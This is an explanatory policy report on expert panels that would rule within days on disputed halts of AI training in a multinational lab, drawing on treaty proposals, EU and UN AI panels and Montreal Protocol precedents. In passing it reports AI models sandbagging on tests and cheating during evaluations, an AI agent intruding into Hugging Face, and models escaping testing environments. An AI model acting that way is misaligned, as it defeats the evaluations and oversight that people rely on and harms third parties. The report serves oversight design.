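# Standing and ad hoc expert panels for ruling quickly on disputed halts to AI training

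## What does an expert panel decide when a halt is contested?

An expert panel on training halts would be a small group of technical specialists whose only job would be to decide, within days, whether the evidence supports the claim of danger that led someone to stop training an advanced AI model. Such a panel would be needed when several governments run a laboratory together and one stops the work but another objects. The governments could keep a permanent panel for these disputes or choose experts for each one. It is an open question which would give a quicker and sounder answer.

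Developers train an AI model by running a huge computation that adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A frontier training run takes weeks or months and produces one of the most capable models of its time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that only a few companies could carry one out, and training the most capable systems took up a large fraction of a company's computing power for months. Belfield also pointed out that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release. A safety worry during a run will therefore tend to rest on partial tests of an unfinished model.

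A halt is an order that stops a training run on safety grounds. It becomes a contested halt when another member of the laboratory disputes the facts behind it. A halt need not destroy any work, because engineers save checkpoints during the run, which are copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. Reviewers can test these copies while the run is stopped. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses "checkpoint" differently, to mean an approval gate between stages of development in a proposed government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do nearly all the work people do.

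No joint lab exists in the sense of an AI laboratory that several states own and govern. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to contribute computing time. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the lab's legal body, and the lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

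The idea dates back to at least 2023, when *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* called for a single central facility with methods to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The switches are meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project, but if they work for that, they would also work for a safety halt. It is doubtful that states would ever agree to any of this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the coordination required as "perhaps unprecedented".

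Any account of how a panel would work in a joint lab therefore rests on analogy. The closest comparisons are the bodies that advise on ozone-depleting chemicals, the experts who assist in trade disputes, medicine regulators, fast arbitration, and the outsiders who now review AI companies' models. These provide good evidence on how long it takes to convene experts and get an answer, but much less on whether a week is enough to judge a half-trained model.

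### A contested halt in June 2026

A government order to stop a frontier AI system has already led to one public fight, though over access to finished models, not training. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the legal scholar Oren Perez in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

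Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process "grounded in technical facts". The directive remains unpublished, so most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which objected to the directive.

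The government lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By then, Perez reports, Anthropic had trained a classifier (a filter that screens requests) to block the bypass. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Lifting the controls restored access to the models but did not establish who had been right about the original evidence.

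### Three questions, three kinds of judge

Anthropic objected to the order on three grounds. It disputed the facts, because other models could find the same software flaws. It disputed the procedure, because the order had not come through the sort of statutory process it wanted. It also disputed the judgement, because it thought a narrow bypass, even if real, was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people used. A contested halt in a joint lab would raise the same issues, and there is a good case for having different people decide each one.

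Technical experts have to judge whether the evidence supports the claimed danger. They need to rerun the test, read the transcripts, check the scoring and find out whether models already on sale can do the same. Diplomats cannot do that work, and a vote among governments would not make the result more accurate. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that what counts as expertise is far less established in large-scale AI risk than in nuclear safety. It cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they perceived the risk. Whoever picks the experts therefore has some influence over the panel's answer.

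Whether the halting state followed the rules is a matter for lawyers. They would determine whether the lab's charter allowed one member to order a halt alone, and whether that member gave notice and handed over the required evidence. Perez treats who may stop what, under which conditions, and against whose objection as a separate dimension of any power to stop a machine. The separation matters because a state might skip the notice period and still be right that the model is dangerous. A system that restarted a dangerous run to punish a notice violation would be a poor one.

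Governments should decide whether the risk is acceptable. Two scientists may agree that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a model helping someone build a weapon, yet disagree on whether to continue training it. Their scientific training doesn't make either of them the better judge of that. Governments at least answer to the people who would suffer the harm or go without the benefits. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach, placing a technical body under the oversight of a political council.

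The hardest boundary for a panel to maintain is the one between questions of fact and judgments about acceptable risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with the power to halt training, and would confine it "as far as possible" to technical safety, leaving strategy to the wider policy establishment. But it also has the board set the acceptable level of risk, a decision that an elected government has a better claim to make. The paper rightly concedes in a footnote that there is no bright line between technical safety and strategy, since worry about a rival's progress can change how much risk a reviewer will tolerate. This problem is greater when the rivals are represented on the same panel.

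Governments can narrow what a panel must decide by setting the threshold before any dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of large-scale core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. People may dispute that number, but once it is in force, whether a design meets it is a factual question. Existing AI frameworks contain no equivalent figure, and the probability that a half-trained model will cause a catastrophe may be impossible to estimate credibly. It would be more workable to define the threshold as an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and have the panel decide whether the model has it.

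The members would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof, which experts cannot do for them. The same expert findings could lead to a halt being lifted or kept in place, depending on what the charter says about this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a paused run resume only after the technical team presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is tolerable, and suggests requiring a supermajority vote. It acknowledges that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training. Under the paper's rule, a member who objects that the danger is unproven would lose even if the objection were true. If the halting state had to prove the danger instead, the halt would end whenever it failed to do so, even if the danger were real and the tests were too crude to show it.

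### Kinds of panel and kinds of finding

A standing panel has its members, rules and staff in place before any dispute. An ad hoc panel is a group of experts chosen for one dispute after it has begun. A roster is a compromise in which the members approve a list of experts in advance and draw a panel from it for each case. This saves some of the vetting, but someone still has to choose panelists who are free that week.

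*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses a smaller version of the choice between ad hoc and standing panels, in a proposal on who should decide when researchers may withhold dangerous results. For each decision, it would convene a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside specialist. For a higher tier of claims, it would require a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes. On this view, the case for a permanent body is stronger when the decision is graver. Giving the lead researcher a seat on the committee is equivalent, in a joint lab, to letting the halting state's own scientists help judge its halt.

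Findings can also be either advisory, which members are free to ignore, or binding, which members must treat as settled. The expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, is purely advisory. It gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has somewhat more power, because the Department of Energy must let it into nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, though the department need not accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners make binding policy.

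*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues for binding powers and cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. Four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy in 1945, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. For a contested halt, a binding finding could be narrow. The members could promise to accept the panel's finding on whether a test was sound, but keep the decision to restart for themselves.

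### Member A, Member B and the seven days

Suppose Member A of a joint lab halts a frontier training run on day 0. Member A cites a dangerous-capability test, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Member B says the test was faulty, perhaps because the scoring counted failed attacks as successes or the answers had leaked into the training data. The members want a ruling by day 7, well under half the time the June 2026 dispute took.

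The panel could find the test sound, find it faulty, or report that it cannot tell. Finding the test faulty would mean that Member A had not made its case, not that the model was safe. Models can underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score on a repeat test is weaker evidence than a layman would expect. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat. If the panel cannot tell by day 7, only a default rule for whether the halt continues or ends can keep the members from starting the argument over.

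Four criteria allow a comparison between standing panels, ad hoc panels and the real bodies that resemble them. Speed is the number of days from the halt to a usable finding, including the time to appoint the experts and obtain their security clearances. Independence means freedom from ties to Member A, to Member B and to the lab's own staff, who may have spent a year on the training run. Access to model evidence means access to the weights, checkpoints, training logs, test results and transcripts, without which reviewers have to take somebody's word. Accuracy is how often later, fuller work confirms the finding. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because when a halt prevents a disaster, there is no event to show that the halt was needed.

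Speed and accuracy conflict, and a panel that neglects either one gives its members a reason to cheat. If a review takes months, a member that wants to hold up the lab, to extract a concession elsewhere or to let its own companies catch up, needs no real evidence, because it gets the delay even if it loses the case. If the review is fast but careless and tends to uphold halts, the same member can stop the run with any thin report. If it tends to reject them, members who are impatient for the model can use a rushed finding to dismiss a genuine warning. Perez insists on weighing both errors, stopping too little and stopping too much, but data on them are lopsided. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 AI incidents in his analysis, nobody stopped the system. Those cases come from a database of harms, so they can show that people often fail to stop a dangerous system, but very little about how often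 someone stops a safe one.

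## Who would rule on a dispute under the AI agreements proposed so far?

The most detailed international AI agreements that researchers have proposed would leave rulings on disputed halts to governments or to their own safety institutes. None would let an independent panel make the final ruling. Two standing scientific panels on AI already exist, one in the EU and one at the UN, but they can only advise.

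### A council with vetoes and a technical body

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation) and subject runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to inspection. Some models from 2025 already exceed the 10^24 ceiling, so a joint lab could do a frontier training run only if the treaty's technical body granted an exemption.

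Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, though other states could join later, and it would need consensus for any new decision. The Coalition Technical Body would be a permanent organisation whose divisions would include chip tracking, technical reviews and legal compliance. It would not vote. The Council would appoint a Director-General to run it for four years and could recall them at any time. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

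That veto could block a pause in training. Under Article IV, the technical body could demand checkpoints from a monitored run and order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is the closest the treaty comes to a safety halt, and one advantage is that staff scientists would order it, not a rival government. But Article III makes no exception for pause orders, so the United States could veto a pause on an American run, and China could veto one on a Chinese run. A country outside the Council would have no veto. In a joint lab with the same rules, a member with a veto could block a halt despite the scientists' finding.

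Another provision in Article III is more useful as a model. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. In a joint lab, the experts' provisional ruling could likewise take effect at once and expire on a fixed date unless the governments confirmed it. The expiry rule would still favour one side. If a halt lapsed without unanimous support, a member that wanted to resume training would only have to withhold its support until the halt expired.

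### Five days for an answer, and no deadline for a ruling

Under the dispute procedure in Article XI, a state with a concern about another state raises it with that state, the Director-General and the Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such a reply, and thought even five might be too long.

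If the reply does not settle the dispute, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The Council itself then decides whether there was a violation. It could respond by requiring more monitoring, requiring the surrender of AI hardware or calling for sanctions.

The treaty would set a deadline for the accused state's reply, but Article XI sets none for the Council's ruling. This is a strange omission, because the drafters hoped that a timetable of hours and days would persuade states to wait for a ruling before taking "Protective Actions", which could include sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

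Inspections have a similar problem. Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council must agree to it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles that leave it. The inspected and requesting states must both approve the inspectors. The technical body would help keep a roster of inspectors, which should save time, but Article X sets no deadline for the two states to agree on names.

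Suppose Members A and B both sat on a council with these rules, and B complained on day 0 about A's halt. A would have until day 5 to explain its dangerous-capability test, which would leave two days for the referral, the technical session and a decision. A could block that decision by withholding its consent, and the halt would then continue past day 7 even if every scientist in the room thought the test was faulty. Requiring consensus sets an unstated default that favours whoever has already acted. If A had instead complained about a run that B refused to stop, the same rule would have let B keep the run going.

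The procedure also fits a contested halt poorly because it is mainly for dealing with suspected breaches. Parties may raise concerns about "ambiguous situations", but the Council's listed remedies depend on finding a violation. A member that stopped a shared run on thin evidence might have broken no rule, and restarting a run is not among the remedies. The nearest equivalent is the Council's review of Protective Actions under Article XII, which would judge whether a state's forcible attempt to stop someone else's AI project was necessary and proportionate. That review would come after the attempt and has no deadline either.

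A panel would need a neutral place to repeat a test, and Article XIII provides one. The technical body could require evaluations of models from declared runs and have its own officials carry them out at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. The stated purpose is to learn whether the treaty's thresholds need revising, but the same staff could presumably rerun Member A's test. Member B might not learn much from the rerun, because officials from the parties may receive only a summary of the results, and a state gets no access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. B could not tell from a summary whether A had counted failed attacks as successes. The United States and China could learn more, because Article X entitles them to all the information the technical body receives or generates.

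### Would states accept the experts' view of risk?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers a scenario in which NATO members and China have capped the computation used in training. One option he discusses is to require approval from a council of AI safety experts, which would meet regularly, before the cap is raised. This would be a slower decision than ruling on a disputed halt.

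Finke mainly worries about what the states would ask this council. They could ask for an overall forecast, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction within 25 years, with and without the limits. A government that weighs the dangers differently might reject the answer, perhaps because it cares more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control. The governments might also all be more cautious than the experts, or all less cautious. States that foresaw such disagreements would regard the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

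The alternative is to give the experts narrower questions. Finke suggests either a list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solution would provide a foundation for safe AI, or a requirement that a capable model produce no harmful output in a defined test. Even a defined test can mislead. In an exercise Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

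Finke's objection is much weaker against a panel on disputed halts that rules only on the evidence and lets governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

Finke ultimately recommends a weaker body than the expert council. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would protect states from conditions they found too lax or too strict, but it would not help with a dispute that needs an answer in a week. Finke also warns that if the limits could end only once a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state would gain considerable influence over whether they stayed in force. A halting state would have similar leverage if a run could resume only with its consent.

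*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give experts more responsibility. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would periodically examine any model above a compute threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. A joint international research lab would have to submit to the same audits, although other proposals would exempt such a lab from their limits.

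The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but under the detailed provisions the institutes would determine whether the risk was unacceptable, and the states would then have to make sure that development paused. The burden of proof is on the developer, who must convince the institutes that the risk is not unacceptable. This might never be possible, since the UK's institute has said, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

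The proposal does not specify what happens when two institutes disagree. It has no voting rule for the network, no appeal and no time limit. This would be a serious problem because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, and the others would then have to recognise its results. If Member A's institute had run the disputed test, Member B could not recognise the result without conceding the point it contests. The institutes would also decide how much risk is acceptable, so B would have reason to suspect that A's government had influenced the decision.

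The same paper recounts an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Failing a test is weaker evidence of safety if models can underperform on purpose. But passing would still not prove that a model is dangerous, so a panel could find Member A's test sound and leave the members arguing over what it implied. Righetti proposed designing tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with the model's help. The members would need to choose such tests well before a dispute, because nobody could organise a trial like that in seven days.

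### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts is the nearest thing to a working standing panel on frontier AI. The AI Act provides for this panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and may not work for an AI provider.

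The Commission took almost a year to set up the panel, opening applications on 16 June 2025 and announcing the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It had to balance nationalities, with no more than three experts from any one country. A joint lab whose members all wanted their own nationals on a panel could expect similar delays, so it would do better to appoint the panel before a halt.

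The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a majority of the members, or at least 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. If the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the information arrives, so the decision can take longer.

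Getting evidence from a company requires a separate request, which a panel member assigned to a task can make only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office has two weeks to process that request too, and may refuse it. If it agrees, the Commission asks the company for the material, and only the assigned member and up to two contributors may see it. A panel that needed documents before it could issue an alert might thus wait four weeks for the AI Office, plus however long the company took to answer. The office could act sooner, but Member A and Member B could not count on that.

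Even then, the Commission would decide what to do, not the panel. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to take safety measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are designed for products on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A half-trained model in a joint lab would be even further from the market.

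The panel's record is short. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. One of the year's best-known incidents, an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had happened more than ten weeks earlier. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, it was still scoping its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert. Having 60 good people in place did not by itself produce a quick judgement, but this is weak evidence about the panel's speed, since nobody had asked it for a finding by a certain date.

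The staff behind a panel may matter more than its members. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained powers to demand access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they have to cover every provider that the rules reach. A joint lab's panel would have only one lab to watch, so it could manage with a smaller staff if they already knew the lab's systems when a dispute began.

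The EU's way of drawing small teams from its full panel would be worth copying. For each task, the Commission can appoint a lead member and two contributors from the panel's 60 members, after considering their expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest. In a contested halt, three people who already had clearance could start reading transcripts on the first day. Much of the time saved would be lost if 31 colleagues had to approve their finding.

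### The UN panel and the proposals of late 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is further from being able to judge a halt. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, with 40 members serving in a personal capacity, to assess existing research and publish a yearly summary. It has no power to examine a lab's model or to decide a complaint by one government against another. Scholefield and colleagues report that, before the panel existed, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended that it cover AI's benefits as well as its risks and involve policymakers, as the UN's climate panel does. That is sensible for a report meant to win wide agreement, but policymakers from Member A and Member B would hinder a review of whether A had scored its test correctly.

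Governments have since begun to ask for a more active body. Finland and Norway started an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported in October that the EU had backed the initiative despite resistance from the United States (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers urged EU leaders to support it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

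A body that monitored AI labs continuously would have trained staff and working relationships before any dispute, which could save days when a halt came. It would still need a mandate to issue findings that a member disliked. The November letter's more immediate request is for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on what companies declare about themselves. A panel ruling on disputed halts would need the same ability to check test results itself.

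## How do the Montreal Protocol's standing panels reach a finding?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. It has been universally ratified, with 198 parties. A 2016 amendment extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

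The EU and UN panels on AI are too new to have much of a record, but the Protocol's expert panels have advised governments for more than thirty-five years. Governments mostly trust the panels' findings but wait months for them, largely because the treaty's work is scheduled around annual meetings.

### Three panels, and what they may not judge

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. The parties have kept three permanent panels, which date from 1989 and 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, although Article 6, read literally, would allow a new set of experts each time.

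The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, tracks the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on substitutes for the controlled chemicals and their cost. The technology panel is the most useful model for a joint lab because it also reviews requests from individual governments.

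The technology panel has about 20 members, who serve renewable terms of up to four years. It has five technical committees of about 20 people each, which cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Members serve as individuals, disclose their interests every year and take no instructions from governments. They work by consensus and must report minority views.

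These rules come from *Decision XXIV/8*, adopted in 2012 by the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the annual conference at which governments take decisions. Under the decision, the panel may address only technical and economic questions that the parties have asked it. It may not evaluate or recommend policy, and it "does not judge the merit or success of national plans, strategies, or regulations".

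The ban on policy advice would suit a panel on AI halts, but the ban on judging national decisions would cause trouble, because a halt by Member A is a government's decision. A could argue that any finding against its dangerous-capability test was a verdict on its safety policy. The joint lab's charter would have to state that the panel may examine the facts behind a halt, even if it may not rule on whether halting was wise.

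The ozone panels take their questions from the parties as a group, so a government that dislikes a question can try to negotiate its removal. A joint lab's charter should instead let a complaint from Member B alone start a case.

### One nomination, step by step

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil before planting. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, apart from a few exempt purposes such as quarantine treatment. A government can also request a critical-use exemption for farmers. Under the Meeting of the Parties' *Decision IX/6*, a use is critical only if going without the gas would significantly disrupt the market and no feasible substitute is acceptable for health and the environment.

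The methyl bromide committee checks each request, or nomination, against these criteria. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or it can say that it cannot assess the request and ask for more information. It has recommended less than a government wanted when the government failed to show that it had no alternative, so the burden of proof is on the government. This review is the closest the Protocol comes to having a panel judge one state's factual claim.

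In 2024 only Canada submitted a nomination, asking for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. The main source for the timetable is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). It gives the filing deadline as 24 January 2023, evidently a misprint for 2024, and puts Canada's filing "around" that date.

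| Step | Date in 2024 | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for nominations | 24 January | 0 |
| Committee meets in Ho Chi Minh City and agrees on an interim recommendation | 11–14 March | 47–50 |
| Panel issues its interim report | May | 98–128 |
| Panel presents the recommendation to the parties' working group in Montreal | 8–12 July | 166–170 |
| Panel issues its final report | August | 190–220 |
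| Parties approve the exemption at their annual meeting in Bangkok | 28 October–1 November | 278–282 |

Canada waited about nine months, or forty times as long as the seven days in which Members A and B want a ruling. The experts met for only four days of the nine months. Before the meeting, they did a preliminary review and sent Canada questions, which it answered. Canada spent most of the remaining time waiting for the next scheduled report or conference. A joint lab could avoid nearly all of that waiting, but its panel would still need time to ask questions and get answers.

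Canada was asking for 26 percent less than it had received for 2024, to treat a crop that the committee had been reviewing for about twenty years, and no member dissented. The case therefore does not show that experts could resolve a hard AI dispute in four days.

Preparation also helped keep the meeting short. The committee applies the same standard presumptions to every country's request and takes the applicant's last approved exemption as a baseline. It can change the presumptions only if the parties approve at the annual meeting in the year before the assessment. Applicants therefore know the presumptions in advance, and the committee cannot alter them to suit one applicant. The equivalent in a joint lab would be a scoring method for each dangerous-capability test, agreed before any halt. Members A and B could then argue only about whether A had followed the method. But revising it once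 a year would be too slow, because the answers to a test can leak into training data at any time.

The committee could give sensible advice about one nursery, but its access to evidence is much weaker than a panel on halts would need. It depends heavily on what governments report, and many do not have to report their stocks of methyl bromide. Canada declared no stocks, but the committee thinks unreported stocks elsewhere may total about 1,000 tonnes, some 350 times the amount it was reviewing.

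### Have the parties ever overruled the committee?

The committee's recommendations are not binding, and the parties make the final decision by consensus. In July 2026 the parties disagreed over who would sit on a compliance committee, but they reached a consensus. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) reports that the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, had hoped to avoid a vote because it would have been the first under the Protocol.

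Consensus on methyl bromide was hard to reach at first. Governments needed two informal consultations and an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to deal with the first exemptions, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Developed countries asked for about 18,700 tonnes for 2005, and the parties approved about 16,050. By 2024 the parties had made the experts' findings harder to ignore. In *Decision XXXVI/8*, which approved Canada's 2.85 tonnes, they called the committee's work independent and robust and added that "all parties should strive to respect the results".

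A clear case of the parties departing from the committee's advice is hard to find, and the best candidate again involves Canada's strawberries. Tateya, in *Methyl Bromide Overseas Circumstances*, writes that the committee, of which he was a member, declined to recommend Canada's request for 2017. Health authorities had resisted the substitute, chloropicrin, because they could not confirm that it would stay out of the island's drinking water. But the methyl bromide product already used there was 40 percent chloropicrin, and none had turned up in the drinking water. Canada had also budgeted nothing for research on alternatives since 2014.

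Canada held back its request at the parties' 2015 meeting, so they had nothing to decide. Yet the technology panel's 2024 report lists 5.261 tonnes as approved for Canada for 2017, the same as for 2016. Either the committee later changed its advice or the parties approved the amount anyway. The events of 2015 are more informative, because Canada apparently preferred to wait rather than ask other governments to overrule the experts in public.

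The committee has treated the island's regulations inconsistently. In 2015 it regarded chloropicrin as a usable substitute despite the health authorities' doubts. In 2024 it accepted that the island's government allowed only mixtures of methyl bromide and chloropicrin. It recommended the full amount and urged Canada to consider the alternatives. A panel on halts would have similar trouble if Member A's national rules limited which tests outsiders could run.

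Later events give weak support to the committee's 2015 view. Canada promised not to apply for 2026, and in June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, as Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reported. But new methods could have appeared in those ten years, so the cancellation does not prove that the nursery could have managed without the gas in 2017.

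### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

The Protocol has a faster procedure for emergencies. Under *Decision IX/7*, which the Meeting of the Parties adopted in 1997, a government can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency once it notifies the Secretariat. The Secretariat and the technology panel then assess the use against the ordinary critical-use criteria. They report to the next Meeting of the Parties, which can give guidance for future emergencies and reconsider the limit. The treaty database InforMEA still lists the decision as active, with the limit unchanged.

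Twenty tonnes was small compared with the amounts governments requested for 2005, but it is seven times the amount Canada sought in 2024 through an application that took nine months. It is unclear how often governments have used the rule. That number would help show whether states abuse a power to act first.

A joint lab could use the same sequence. Member A would notify the panel and stop the run at once, for no longer than a fixed number of days, and the experts would then apply their usual criteria. Like the 20-tonne cap, the time limit would restrict the damage one government can do before anyone checks its reasons.

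Acting first is easier to justify for a halt than for a pesticide, because a stopped run can resume, while nobody can recover the gas once a farmer has released it. The weakness of *Decision IX/7* is its lack of a penalty for a government whose claimed emergency was unconvincing. A joint lab would need such a penalty to deter halts based on weak evidence.

At the same meeting, the parties adopted another emergency rule for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then used in asthma inhalers. Under *Decision IX/20*, the Secretariat can approve an emergency transfer of one country's CFC allowance to another after consulting the technology panel. The countries need not wait for the annual meeting, because the transfer stays within an amount the parties have already authorised. This is the Protocol's best example of a permanent panel making faster decisions possible, since an expert body that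 existed only during conferences could not be consulted between them. Members of a joint lab could similarly let a panel extend a halt by a few days, up to a limit they had set beforehand.

### Task forces and unexplained emissions

When a question needs expertise that the technology panel and its committees lack, the panel can set up a temporary task force. It chooses people from the panel, the committees and outside, and dissolves the task force when the work is done. A task force normally lasts no more than a year, and the parties must approve a longer one. It is in effect an ad hoc panel that a standing panel assembles, and it starts with rules, a secretariat and some experienced members.

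A task force of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel usually takes about half a year to produce a first report. In October 2023 the parties requested a study on managing refrigerants from production to disposal, and a task force delivered it in May 2024. The panel's *Progress Report* (2024), also delivered that May, answered four other requests from the October meeting. The schedule follows the parties' conferences, with the panel reporting each spring in time for their working group in July.

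The most recent example took just as long. In November 2025, the parties asked how much money developing countries would need from the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, and in May 2026 a task force answered with a range of $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. Sollberger and colleagues report that delegates then spent much of a week in July questioning the task force's assumptions. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist", while several countries that use small amounts of the chemicals wanted the estimates to cover more of their costs. Delegates asked the task force for a supplementary report using other assumptions.

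An unexpected problem can take longer still. Unexplained emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the treaty was supposed to have eliminated, came to light in 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *High Stakes* found it legitimate to ask whether the Protocol's institutions were fit for purpose. At least ten months after the news, when the parties met on 4–8 November 2019, the emissions were still a leading subject, according to Mahapatra (2019) in *Montreal Protocol Countries Make Key Decisions in Rome*.

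A similar puzzle over HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, has a clearer timetable. The parties requested reports on it in October 2023 and an update in 2024. The scientific and technology panels presented their updates in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Atmospheric measurements still implied emissions 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than the panels could account for from reports and estimates, and the panels had found no new source. The parties asked for another update, due at their next meeting in November 2026.

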